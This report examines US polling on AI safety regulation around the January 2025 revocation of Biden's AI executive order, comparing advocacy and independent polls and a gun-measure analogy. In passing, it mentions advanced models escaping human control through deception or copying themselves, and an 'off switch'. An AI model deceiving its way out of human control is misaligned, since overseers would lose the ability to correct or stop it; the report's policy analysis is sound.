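# Public Support for AI Regulation During the 2025 Rollbacks, and Why It Carried Little Political Cost

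## What was rolled back in early 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, US pollsters repeatedly found that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI safety rules, meaning legal duties on the developers of advanced AI, such as testing their systems, reporting to the government, guarding against theft, or getting approval before release. In early 2025, governments instead withdrew or weakened safety rules and commitments they had already made, which this report calls rollbacks. On 20 January, hours into his second term, President Donald Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety. In February, an international summit in Paris shifted its focus from the risks of AI to its opportunities. The officials responsible for these rollbacks faced no visible political consequences.

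What the American order did, who had wanted it and how it ended help explain why elected politicians, who ought to fear majorities, rolled back AI regulation despite public support.

### The order and where it came from

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages were instructions to federal agencies, which had to write standards, study AI's effects on workplaces and schools, and keep their own AI tools from harming people.

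Section 4.2 was the part that applied directly to companies. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception.

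Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of its red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

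Until the Commerce Department settled on a better criterion, the reporting requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

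All of this was a duty to report. Nothing in section 4.2 made a company wait for permission, or fix a fault before release.

Biden's AI order had a thin legal basis because Congress had passed no new law to support it. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Fortune (2024) pointed out during the election campaign that broad AI rules would need an act of Congress. A later president cannot repeal such an act alone but can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, as Biden did with several of Trump's orders on regulation on his first day in office in January 2021. Adam Thierer, a critic of the AI order at a free-market think tank, complained in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive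 decree".

The order also had no popular movement behind it. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes a project that began within the administration. Biden told his staff to move fast, his science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings. His deputy chief of staff said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain gave Biden more to worry about. The order built on voluntary promises that the big AI companies had made to the White House.

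Barack Obama also helped draft the order, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). The research organisation RAND did too. A letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts and worked mainly on section 4, which contained the reporting duty. The letter attacked RAND, so its account of RAND's motives deserves some suspicion, but RAND itself had acknowledged giving initial recommendations.

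Labor and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, pushed the White House hard, mostly over discrimination and other present-day harms. But these groups were organised allies of the Democratic Party, and they applied this pressure in meetings with officials. Boak and O'Brien mention no marches, petitions or flood of calls to Congress. Hardly any ordinary voters had fought for the rule, so they had less reason to notice when it was rolled back.

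### From campaign promise to repeal

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The following July, the Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its platform: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". In the order's place, the platform offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

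The promise had little prominence. The platform opens with twenty pledges in capital letters, on subjects such as the border, inflation, electric vehicles and women's sports, but none on AI. The promise takes up two sentences in the third chapter, between a passage on cryptocurrency and one on space. A writer at Time called the provision "buried". In his 92-minute speech to the party's convention, Trump brought up AI once, to say how much electricity it would need.

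Support for repeal was easier to find among technology investors than among voters. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two prominent venture capitalists, endorsed Trump in the summer of 2024, and Andreessen had criticised the use of a computing threshold to decide which models the government should scrutinise. On their podcast, Horowitz read the Republican platform's promise of repeal aloud, said it sounded like a good plan, and added that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Fortune reported that AI had not become a top concern for voters.

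On 20 January 2025 Trump repealed Biden's AI order, as he had promised. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The AI order takes up a single line, as the 59th item, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening paragraphs cite diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" as reasons for the repeals, but don't mention AI. They also describe the previous administration's practices as "deeply unpopular", although pollsters had found the opposite for the AI order.

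Three days later Trump signed a replacement. The new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order placed no new duty on developers to test or report anything.

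The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), argued that Biden's requirements were needlessly burdensome, would stifle innovation and threatened American leadership in technology. It also presented the repeal as the fulfilment of a promise. That claim had some basis, since Trump had announced the plan more than a year ahead, his party had published it, and he had won. But people vote for a candidate's whole program, and few voters had heard of this pledge, so his win tells us little about what they wanted on AI. The election probably gave Trump permission to repeal the order, but no particular instruction to do so.

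The revocation stopped less than the word suggests, because most of the order consisted of assignments with deadlines, and agencies had largely finished them by January 2025. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) identifies one major provision still in effect, which required companies building the most powerful models to share details with the government before release. Trump ended that requirement on his first day in office. Agencies also froze their remaining AI policy work, according to Eric Gastfriend, director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation.

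Some of Biden's AI measures survived. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, an alert from the business group The Conference Board to its members, noted that Trump had left in place a separate Biden order to speed up the building of data centers on federal land. The US AI Safety Institute, the government body for studying AI risks, had a legal basis apart from the rescinded order, though its future was unclear. The memoranda on the government's use of AI were due to be revised rather than repealed outright. Desouza (2026) describes how the Trump administration turned federal AI policy towards faster adoption.

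The rollback removed one real AI safety rule, the reporting duty, along with many provisions that had already served their purpose. The loss was serious for the debate over AI safety because no other federal rule required developers to show the government their test results. Nothing changed for ordinary chatbot users on 21 January. The reports had gone to the Commerce Department, so only the government and a handful of companies could have noticed that they had stopped.

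### The first weeks

The people who reacted were mostly professionals. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the replacement order "backward looking" and said the next 60 days would show whose rights and safety the administration thought worth protecting. Gastfriend was milder, calling the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy and saying it "shouldn't come as a surprise". Not all experts regretted the loss of Biden's order. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, an article in a newsletter for AI practitioners, criticised it for guarding against hypothetical risks and called its computing threshold a poor proxy for danger.

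The wider public's opinion is hard to know because the main pollsters did not ask. They had many other policies to cover, since Trump signed 26 executive orders on his first day, against a previous modern record of nine. *What do Americans think of Trump's executive actions* (Radcliffe, Rakich and colleagues, 2025) gathers polling on 15 of the new policies, including the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but has none on AI. *Do Americans support Trump's Day 1 executive orders* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2025) covers immigration, the pardons for the Capitol rioters, climate, energy and federal workers, but also omits AI.

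Polls over the next few weeks had the same gap. *Majority of Americans are Concerned Trump's Government Cuts Will Go Too Far* (Cousens, 2025) reports a survey from around the start of February that asked 1,000 registered voters which of Trump's first actions they had heard about. Of these voters, 79 percent had heard at least something about the pardons, and 41 percent about an order on Medicare drug prices. The report does not mention the AI order. Its closest question was about technology executives' influence over the administration, which 50 percent thought was a bad thing and 37 percent a good one. In mid-February, YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) covered 14 policies, including ones on plastic straws and abolishing the penny. The only one involving AI was a government chatbot for citizens, which 30 percent supported and 44 percent opposed.

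Groups with a stake in AI policy did ask about AI. In the week of the revocation, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published a poll in which 64 percent sided with those arguing for cybersecurity requirements and 15 percent with those arguing against. Support barely differed by party, at 64 percent of Democrats, 65 percent of independents and 64 percent of Republicans (AIPI, 2025). Two weeks later, a think tank paid for the survey behind the Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* (2025). A poll about AI prompts respondents to think about the subject, so general polls are a better guide to what people were arguing about that month, and AI hardly came up in them.

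Biden's executive order on AI was popular, yet more voters approved of Trump than disapproved shortly after he revoked it. Soon after Biden signed the order, 69 percent of registered voters supported it and 15 percent opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*. Among Republicans, 64 percent supported it. The institute is an advocacy group, but Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* likewise found that more than 70 percent of each party favoured developing standards for safety tests. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. Nine days after that, Quinnipiac University's *Trump Begins Second Term Stronger Than the First* (2025) found that 46 percent of voters approved of his work and 43 percent disapproved, which put his approval ten points above its level at the start of his first term.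 By 4 February, an average of polls in RealClearPolling's *Trump's Least and Most Popular Executive Orders* (2025) had him at 49.4 percent approval against 44.8.

Those ratings rule out a large and lasting backlash, the kind one might expect from the seven-in-ten figure, but they can't prove that the revocation lost him no support. They mix the effects of dozens of decisions with the goodwill that new presidents usually enjoy, and a poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points. If the revocation had turned one voter in a hundred against him, the change would have been too small to detect.

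The 69 percent is stated support, the share of respondents who favour a policy when a pollster asks about it. Stated support differs from salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, and from intensity, which is how much a person would give up, in votes, money or time, to get their way on an issue. Political cost is the votes, seats, money or allies that an official loses, or expects to lose, because of a decision. Trump would have had to fear such a loss on 20 January for the polls to hold him back.

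## Stated support: what the polls of 2023 to 2025 found

Much of the polling on AI safety rules in these years came from one advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Daniel Colson founded to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. When AIPI released its first survey, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it wanted to pressure lawmakers into acting. This does not make its numbers wrong, but AIPI chose the questions, so its results need checking against those of pollsters who had nothing to gain from finding high support.

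The polling firm YouGov did the interviews for that first survey online from 18 to 21 July 2023. Of the 1,001 voters, 65 percent supported making developers show that an advanced model is safe before they release it, and 11 percent opposed this. A package of licences for developers, safety evaluations and independent audits had similar support, with 64 percent in favour and 13 percent opposed. Support was lower for a legally mandated pause on all AI research, with about half in favour and a quarter opposed. All of these proposals went further than the reporting duty in the order Biden signed three months later.

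### Support for Biden's order

The AI Policy Institute poll of 1,132 registered voters that found 69 percent support for Biden's order also asked about the order's parts. The most popular parts included testing requirements, disclosure of AI use, and the provisions meant to stop companies from training powerful models without Americans' knowledge. Seventy-one percent thought the testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and wanted it strengthened, while 10 percent thought it restricted companies too much. That description closely matches the reporting duty Trump ended, so the duty was one of the order's more popular parts.

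In November 2023, Ipsos, a commercial pollster with no stake in the policy, also asked about the order's parts separately. More than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards for safety tests, best practices for detecting AI-made content, guidance to keep AI from discriminating in housing and other federal programs, and cooperation with other countries. Only 43 percent of Republicans supported more federal money for AI research, compared with 60 percent of Democrats. Republicans were evidently willing to withhold support from parts of a Biden order, which makes their support for safety tests more believable.

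### More regulation or less

Support for regulation in general is harder to measure, because the result depends on which answers the pollster offers. In its poll on the order, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported three answers: 75 percent of voters said the government should do more to regulate AI, 18 percent that it had done enough, and 6 percent that it had done too much. AIPI's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, based on a survey of 1,021 voters in January 2024, reports only two: 77 percent for doing more and 23 percent for doing less. That 23 percent is almost exactly the sum of the earlier "enough" and "too much", so the loss of the middle answer probably explains the whole apparent rise in opposition, from 6 to 23 percent within three months. In the January survey, 65 percent of voters, including 57 percent of Republicans, also wanted the government to regulate AI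 rather than leave it to companies.

A much larger independent survey produced a lower figure. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults between 12 and 18 August 2024, mostly online and some by telephone. Pew asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Of the respondents, 58 percent said "not far enough," 21 percent said "too far," and 21 percent were not sure.

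Pew's 58 percent is 19 points below AIPI's 77, but Pew let people say they were unsure, while AIPI's two figures add up to 100 without any unsure respondents. Among the Pew respondents who picked a side, 73 percent were more worried about too little regulation. The remaining four-point difference is within the AIPI poll's margin of error of about five points. This suggests that the two polls would have agreed if Pew had pushed everyone to choose, though the unsure fifth might have split differently from the rest.

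*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans in Pew's survey feared too little regulation. Pew published this in April 2025 but interviewed people before the presidential election, so the survey doesn't measure their reactions to the revocation.

Sixty-two percent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, as did 70 percent of Republicans. Since 58 percent wanted more regulation, at least a fifth of adults must have wanted more of it while expecting the government to do it badly. These people may not mind much when a rule is removed.

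Support for regulation also rose among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, so a change in party mix can't explain the overall increase.

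Fifty-eight percent of these officials opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI, so they were not simply agreeing with everything on the list. Most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, though, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. They also had no direct say over federal policy. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that Republican politicians in general opposed regulating AI in 2023.

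### Caution or speed

The technology industry often argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. AIPI tested this argument on 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is easy to favour.

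Support was lower when AIPI gave voters a harder choice. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to set safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also ended with 50 percent support for limits on AI development. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid development, with almost no difference between the parties, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After the group had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent. The argument about China clearly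 persuaded some people, but limits still led by 17 points in a poll whose sponsor does not advocate regulation.

Gallup found a much wider margin for safety over speed in 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported the rules. In the same survey, 79 percent of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

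Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and its question combined AI safety with data security, which may have raised the figure. Support for the government was weaker when Gallup asked who should be in charge. Of those surveyed, 54 percent thought the government should write rules for AI companies, and 53 percent thought companies should write shared rules together. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI for safety before release, and 48 percent wanted the government to do it.

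### The repeal question

In July 2024, the month in which the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people whether they wanted it repealed. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), an edition of Politico's technology newsletter, reported that 43 percent of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats but still short of a majority.

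Some of the other 57 percent of Republicans may have been unsure rather than opposed to repeal. Robertson gives no figure for those who opposed it, and 29 percent of all respondents were unsure on another question in the poll. Among Republicans, supporters of repeal may even have outnumbered opponents.

Republicans may also have become more opposed to the order since 2023. AIPI had found 64 percent of them in favour of it, so at most 36 percent could have wanted it cancelled. In the meantime Trump had promised to cancel the order, and the platform, as Fortune noted, accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". But each poll probably included only a few hundred Republicans, so chance could account for much of the difference between 36 and 43 percent.

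Few respondents wanted to abolish AI regulation altogether. When AIPI asked what a second Trump administration should do, 29 percent wanted rules as strict as possible, 38 percent wanted to remove barriers but add rules to ensure that AI is safe, and 4 percent wanted to remove all regulations. Among Trump's voters, 44 percent chose the middle option and 3 percent chose full deregulation. A voter who chose the middle option could still have welcomed the repeal of Biden's order if Trump replaced it with some other safety rule.

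### The poll taken during the revocation

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was conducting another poll when Trump revoked the order. It questioned 1,228 people online from 19 to 21 January 2025, and the AI policy newsletter Transformer first published the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. None of the twelve questions in *AIPI Toplines* mentions the order, so the poll measured what people wanted at the time of the revocation, not what they thought of the revocation.

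Three questions described broad approaches to regulation and had respondents choose between two at a time:

- **Safety mandates:** companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government board had certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.
- **No regulation:** developers would face no additional rules, and the law would deal only with people who used AI for illegal purposes.
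- **Ban:** nobody could build AI systems larger than the existing ones until further research had proved that these would be safe.

The table shows the percentage results for these choices and for the poll's main questions about specific policies. In the first three rows, "for" means support for the approach named first.

| Policy | For | Against | Not sure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
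| Safety mandates over no regulation | 73 | 7 | 20 | 74 | 74 |
| Safety mandates over a ban | 58 | 20 | 22 | 62 | 55 |
| A ban over no regulation | 48 | 18 | 34 | 47 | 48 |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers | 68 | 9 | 23 | 68 | 66 |
| A ban on exporting powerful models to potential adversaries | 63 | 15 | 23 | 62 | 66 |
| A law to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent | 56 | 12 | 32 | 63 | 48 |
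| A bill to do this and also fund test facilities, prizes and other research support | 47 | 16 | 38 | 52 | 42 |
| An independent foundation to support NIST | 43 | 18 | 39 | 48 | 40 |

The 73 percent chose government approval before release, which is much stricter than the reporting duty Trump had just ended. The figure also includes people who would have preferred even stricter measures. Support for safety mandates fell to 58 percent when the alternative was a ban.

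The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had used the same description of safety mandates in a June 2024 survey of 1,481 voters. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80 percent preferred this approach, including 84 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans. That survey offered four approaches instead of two, so the seven-point difference between the surveys is weak evidence of a decline.

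Respondents were much less certain about actual institutions and bills. Twenty percent were not sure about safety mandates, compared with 32 percent for the AI Safety Institute and 38 percent for the bill, which less than half supported. Support for safety mandates was identical across the parties, but support for the AI Safety Institute differed by 15 points. Opposition did not increase nearly as much as uncertainty. Even among Republicans, only 19 percent opposed the bill, while 42 percent supported it and 38 percent were not sure.

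Most people supported strict rules in principle, but a politician defending a particular agency or bill would have started with support from about half the public, and one attacking it would have found that many people had no view. Colson told Transformer that leaders of either party could go against their constituents' wishes but should know what those wishes were.

### Support after hearing both sides

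Critics of the AI Policy Institute objected to its polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits. The institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* had reported 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition. Colson then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of AI regulation. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters in September 2024, and the main question presented the arguments for and against the bill.

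The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found a similar result, with 62 percent supporting the bill and 25 percent opposing it. Support was 68 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. The overall lead shrank from 37 points to 15 over further questions. After more arguments from each side, 54 percent agreed with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the pollsters listed well-known people and organisations on each side, the split was 48 to 33.

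The University of Maryland used a similar method in two national surveys, giving people a short briefing and then the strongest arguments on each side before asking for a decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) reported very large majorities in both parties for seven proposals to regulate AI. The university asked several of the questions again from 30 July to 7 August 2025, six months after the revocation and shortly after the White House published an AI plan that opposed regulation.

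Republicans had not followed Trump on AI regulation. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation, found that 79 percent of adults, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats, wanted AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions that affect people's lives, such as those on hiring or healthcare. The overall figure had been 81 percent in 2024. Between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found the arguments against these rules convincing, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing.

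The proposals covered AI that makes decisions about people rather than the most advanced models. They called for government approval, which industry might be expected to resist most, and Republican voters still supported it after half a year of an administration that wanted less regulation. In June 2026, voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

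### Where the advocacy polls run higher

The next table compares the main national polls. The figures are percentages, and a dash means that the pollster's summary gives no number.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Position | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | July 2023, 1,001 voters | Developers must show that models are safe before release | 65 | 11 | – | – |
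| AI Policy Institute | Autumn 2023, 1,132 registered voters | Biden's order | 69 | 15 | – | 64 |
| Ipsos | November 2023, Americans | Standards for safety tests | – | – | Over 70 | Over 70 |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | A careful approach over speed | – | – | 75 | 75 |
| Pew Research Center | August 2024, 5,410 adults | Regulation will not go far enough | 58 | 21 | 64 | 55 |
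| AI Policy Institute | January 2025, 1,228 people | Safety mandates over no regulation | 73 | 7 | 74 | 74 |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025, adults | Safety rules over speed | 80 | 9 | 88 | 79 |
| Program for Public Consultation | July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | A government test before use | 79 | – | 81 | 84 |

In every poll, the side that wanted more caution or more rules was ahead, and it had a majority in both parties wherever a pollster published figures for each. At most, about a third of respondents supported weaker rules or leaving AI to companies. The results came from sponsors with different aims, from opt-in web panels as well as Pew's mixed online and telephone survey, and from questions with and without opposing arguments, so AIPI can't have created this majority through its choice of questions.

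AIPI's numbers were not always the highest. Gallup found more support for safety over speed than AIPI had, and the University of Maryland's 79 percent for a government test falls between AIPI's figures for safety mandates, 80 percent in June 2024 and 73 percent in January 2025. AIPI's figures are clearly higher than Pew's on whether the government should do more, mainly because Pew let people say they were unsure. They also suggest more enthusiasm for government control than Gallup found when it let people choose experts or companies instead.

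The polls also differ on party: AIPI's best-known results show Democrats and Republicans in perfect agreement, while Pew and Gallup both found Republicans nine points less favourable. The Maryland surveys support AIPI on this point, so the gap may depend on the question asked. But a Republican official relying on Pew's survey would have seen that 55 percent of his party's voters feared too little regulation, a much narrower majority to defy than the 74 percent in AIPI's January poll.

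## Whether the support was a settled opinion

A politician who wanted to ignore these polls could argue that the majority was not real. Most people had given little thought to AI rules, but they still answered questions about them, and the answers people give in that situation depend heavily on the wording. On this view, the 74 percent of Republicans who chose safety mandates in January 2025 were reacting to how the question was worded, and a different question would have produced a different majority.

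Many people knew little about AI. In the University of Maryland survey of summer 2025, 30 percent of adults had read or heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 39 percent some, and 31 percent little or nothing (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Even fewer had probably followed the debate about rules for developers, which would help explain why so many people in the January 2025 poll were unsure about particular bills.

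But the support didn't come mainly from people who knew little. In the Maryland survey, independents had heard the least about AI and were the least supportive of government tests, at 63 percent. Support was 93 percent among people with a postgraduate degree and 75 percent among those who had not gone beyond high school. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, and also found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI.

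### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse presented the classic evidence that people answer survey questions without having opinions. He studied Americans whom researchers had interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been slowly changing their minds, their answers would have differed more over four years than over two, but this did not happen. The pattern looked more like a small group with firm views and a large group answering at random. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes. Later critics, including Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed vague questions for much of the switching.

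Random answers alone can't produce a lopsided majority, because they split about evenly between the two sides. In January 2025, 7 percent of respondents preferred no regulation to safety mandates, so at most about 14 percent could have been choosing at random. In the Maryland survey, 79 percent supported government tests and 20 percent opposed them. Even if all the opponents and an equal number of supporters had answered at random, 59 percent would still have supported the tests for some other reason.

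The sceptic therefore has to explain why people without opinions would lean in the same direction. One possible explanation is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Another is one-sided wording, such as a question that mentions a danger but not the downsides of preventing it.

Both probably raised some results in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The pollsters gave respondents no argument against this. When the poll offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent preferred it to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to required safeguards. The proposals differed, but a politician could cite this poll as evidence that a pause had either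 overwhelming support or hardly any.

Party loyalty can also push opinion in one direction, though usually later. Voters who have not thought much about an issue often adopt their party's position once its leaders take sides. If the majority for AI safety rules existed only because nobody had yet told Republicans to oppose them, party loyalty could have ended it.

### Background checks at the ballot box

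Gun policy shows how badly a general poll can overstate support for an actual law. Federal law already required licensed dealers to run background checks on gun buyers, and in November 2016 Maine and Nevada voted on extending the checks to most private sales. Both measures looked certain to pass. Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)* reports a 2013 poll in which about 90 percent of Maine residents favoured checks on all buyers. For Nevada, the political analyst Jonathan Robinson described an estimate of 86 percent, based on survey data, in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*.

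The table shows support at each stage, from these general questions to the vote. The Nevada polls come from Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*.

| Stage | Maine, percent in favour | Nevada, percent in favour |
|---|---|---|
| General question about background checks | 90 | 86 |
| First 2016 poll on the measure | 66 | 66 |
| September 2016 polls | 61 | 58 and 66 |
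| October 2016 polls | 52 | 54 and 59 |
| Vote | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Maine rejected its measure by about 27,000 votes, and Nevada passed its own by fewer than 10,000. When pollsters first asked about the measures themselves, support was already at least 20 points lower than in the general polls, and it fell another 16 to 18 points by election day. These comparisons are rough because the pollsters used different questions and Maine's general poll was three years old.

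Supporters raised more money than opponents, $7.3 million against $1.3 million in Maine and $19.8 million against $6.7 million in Nevada. But opponents could win votes by attacking details that a general poll question leaves out. Gun Owners of Maine, for example, warned that lending a neighbour a rifle to go hunting could become a crime. The issue also became partisan. In a September poll in Nevada, 73 percent of Democrats supported the measure, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

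Robinson and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw compared about 200 ballot measures with survey estimates of opinion in the same states. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7, so the surveys helped predict how people would vote. But the most popular proposals lost the most support between survey and ballot, whether they were liberal ones like background checks or conservative ones like parental consent for abortion. In experiments, support fell when the researchers made clear that a yes vote would change existing policy. This effect was mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour, and it explained only part of the gap between surveys and votes.

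Some pollsters reject the idea that the vote reveals what people really think. One who had worked on a background-check measure argued in The Hill that the polls were the better guide, and noted that three of four such measures had passed, with yes votes between 48 and 63 percent. For other policies, support fell little or not at all between the polls and the vote. The Fulcrum cites a Maine measure against foreign spending on elections, which won 86 percent of the vote after a national survey by the Maryland researchers found 79 percent support for the idea. Guns were probably an unusually hard case, partly because of the "gun control paradox", in which opponents of gun control act on their views more than its supporters do.

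The preference for existing policy would have helped Biden's order in January 2025, because revoking it meant changing policy. If Trump had needed to win a referendum to revoke it, he might well have lost. Once he had revoked it, the same preference worked against anyone who wanted to restore the reporting duty.

### AI rules with the objections included

Respondents to the Maryland survey rated arguments from both sides before they decided, which reproduced some of the pressure of a campaign. The Program for Public Consultation said that experts from each side had reviewed the material.

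Respondents read five arguments for and five against government tests for AI that makes decisions about people. Eighty-three percent found the opening argument for prevention convincing. Sixty percent found the reply convincing that the government should wait for clear evidence of harm and that too much caution would hurt innovation, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. Many people evidently agree with whatever argument is in front of them, as the sceptic expects.

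Between 33 and 47 percent of respondents found each argument for the tests very convincing, compared with 19 to 25 percent for each argument against. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests. 69 percent of respondents and 73 percent of Republicans found it at least somewhat convincing.

Some of the final 79 percent support was lukewarm. In a separate question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70 percent gave it a 6 or higher. At least nine of the 79 percentage points therefore came from people who found the proposal no better than tolerable. Among independents, 63 percent were in favour, but only 52 percent gave a rating above 5.

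The opposition in a real campaign would have been tougher. Several arguments for the tests described actual harm, such as a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people claiming unemployment benefits, while the arguments against were mostly general principles. The description of the proposal also made a flattering comparison between the tests and those for new drugs. No argument about the tests was attributed to a politician.

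The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll covered rules closer to the duty that Trump ended. The table lists some of the poll's questions by level of support, in percent.

| What the pollsters asked | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the most powerful AI should have an "off switch", with no arguments | 86 | 6 | 9 |
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release, with arguments from both sides | 71 | 13 | 16 |
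| A formal government safety review before release, with arguments from both sides | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Government tests for national security risks, with arguments from both sides | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries, with arguments from both sides | 55 | 26 | 19 |

Support was lower when people heard objections or were offered a moderate alternative, but it never fell below half. The questions covered different policies, so wording can't account for all of the 31-point range in support.

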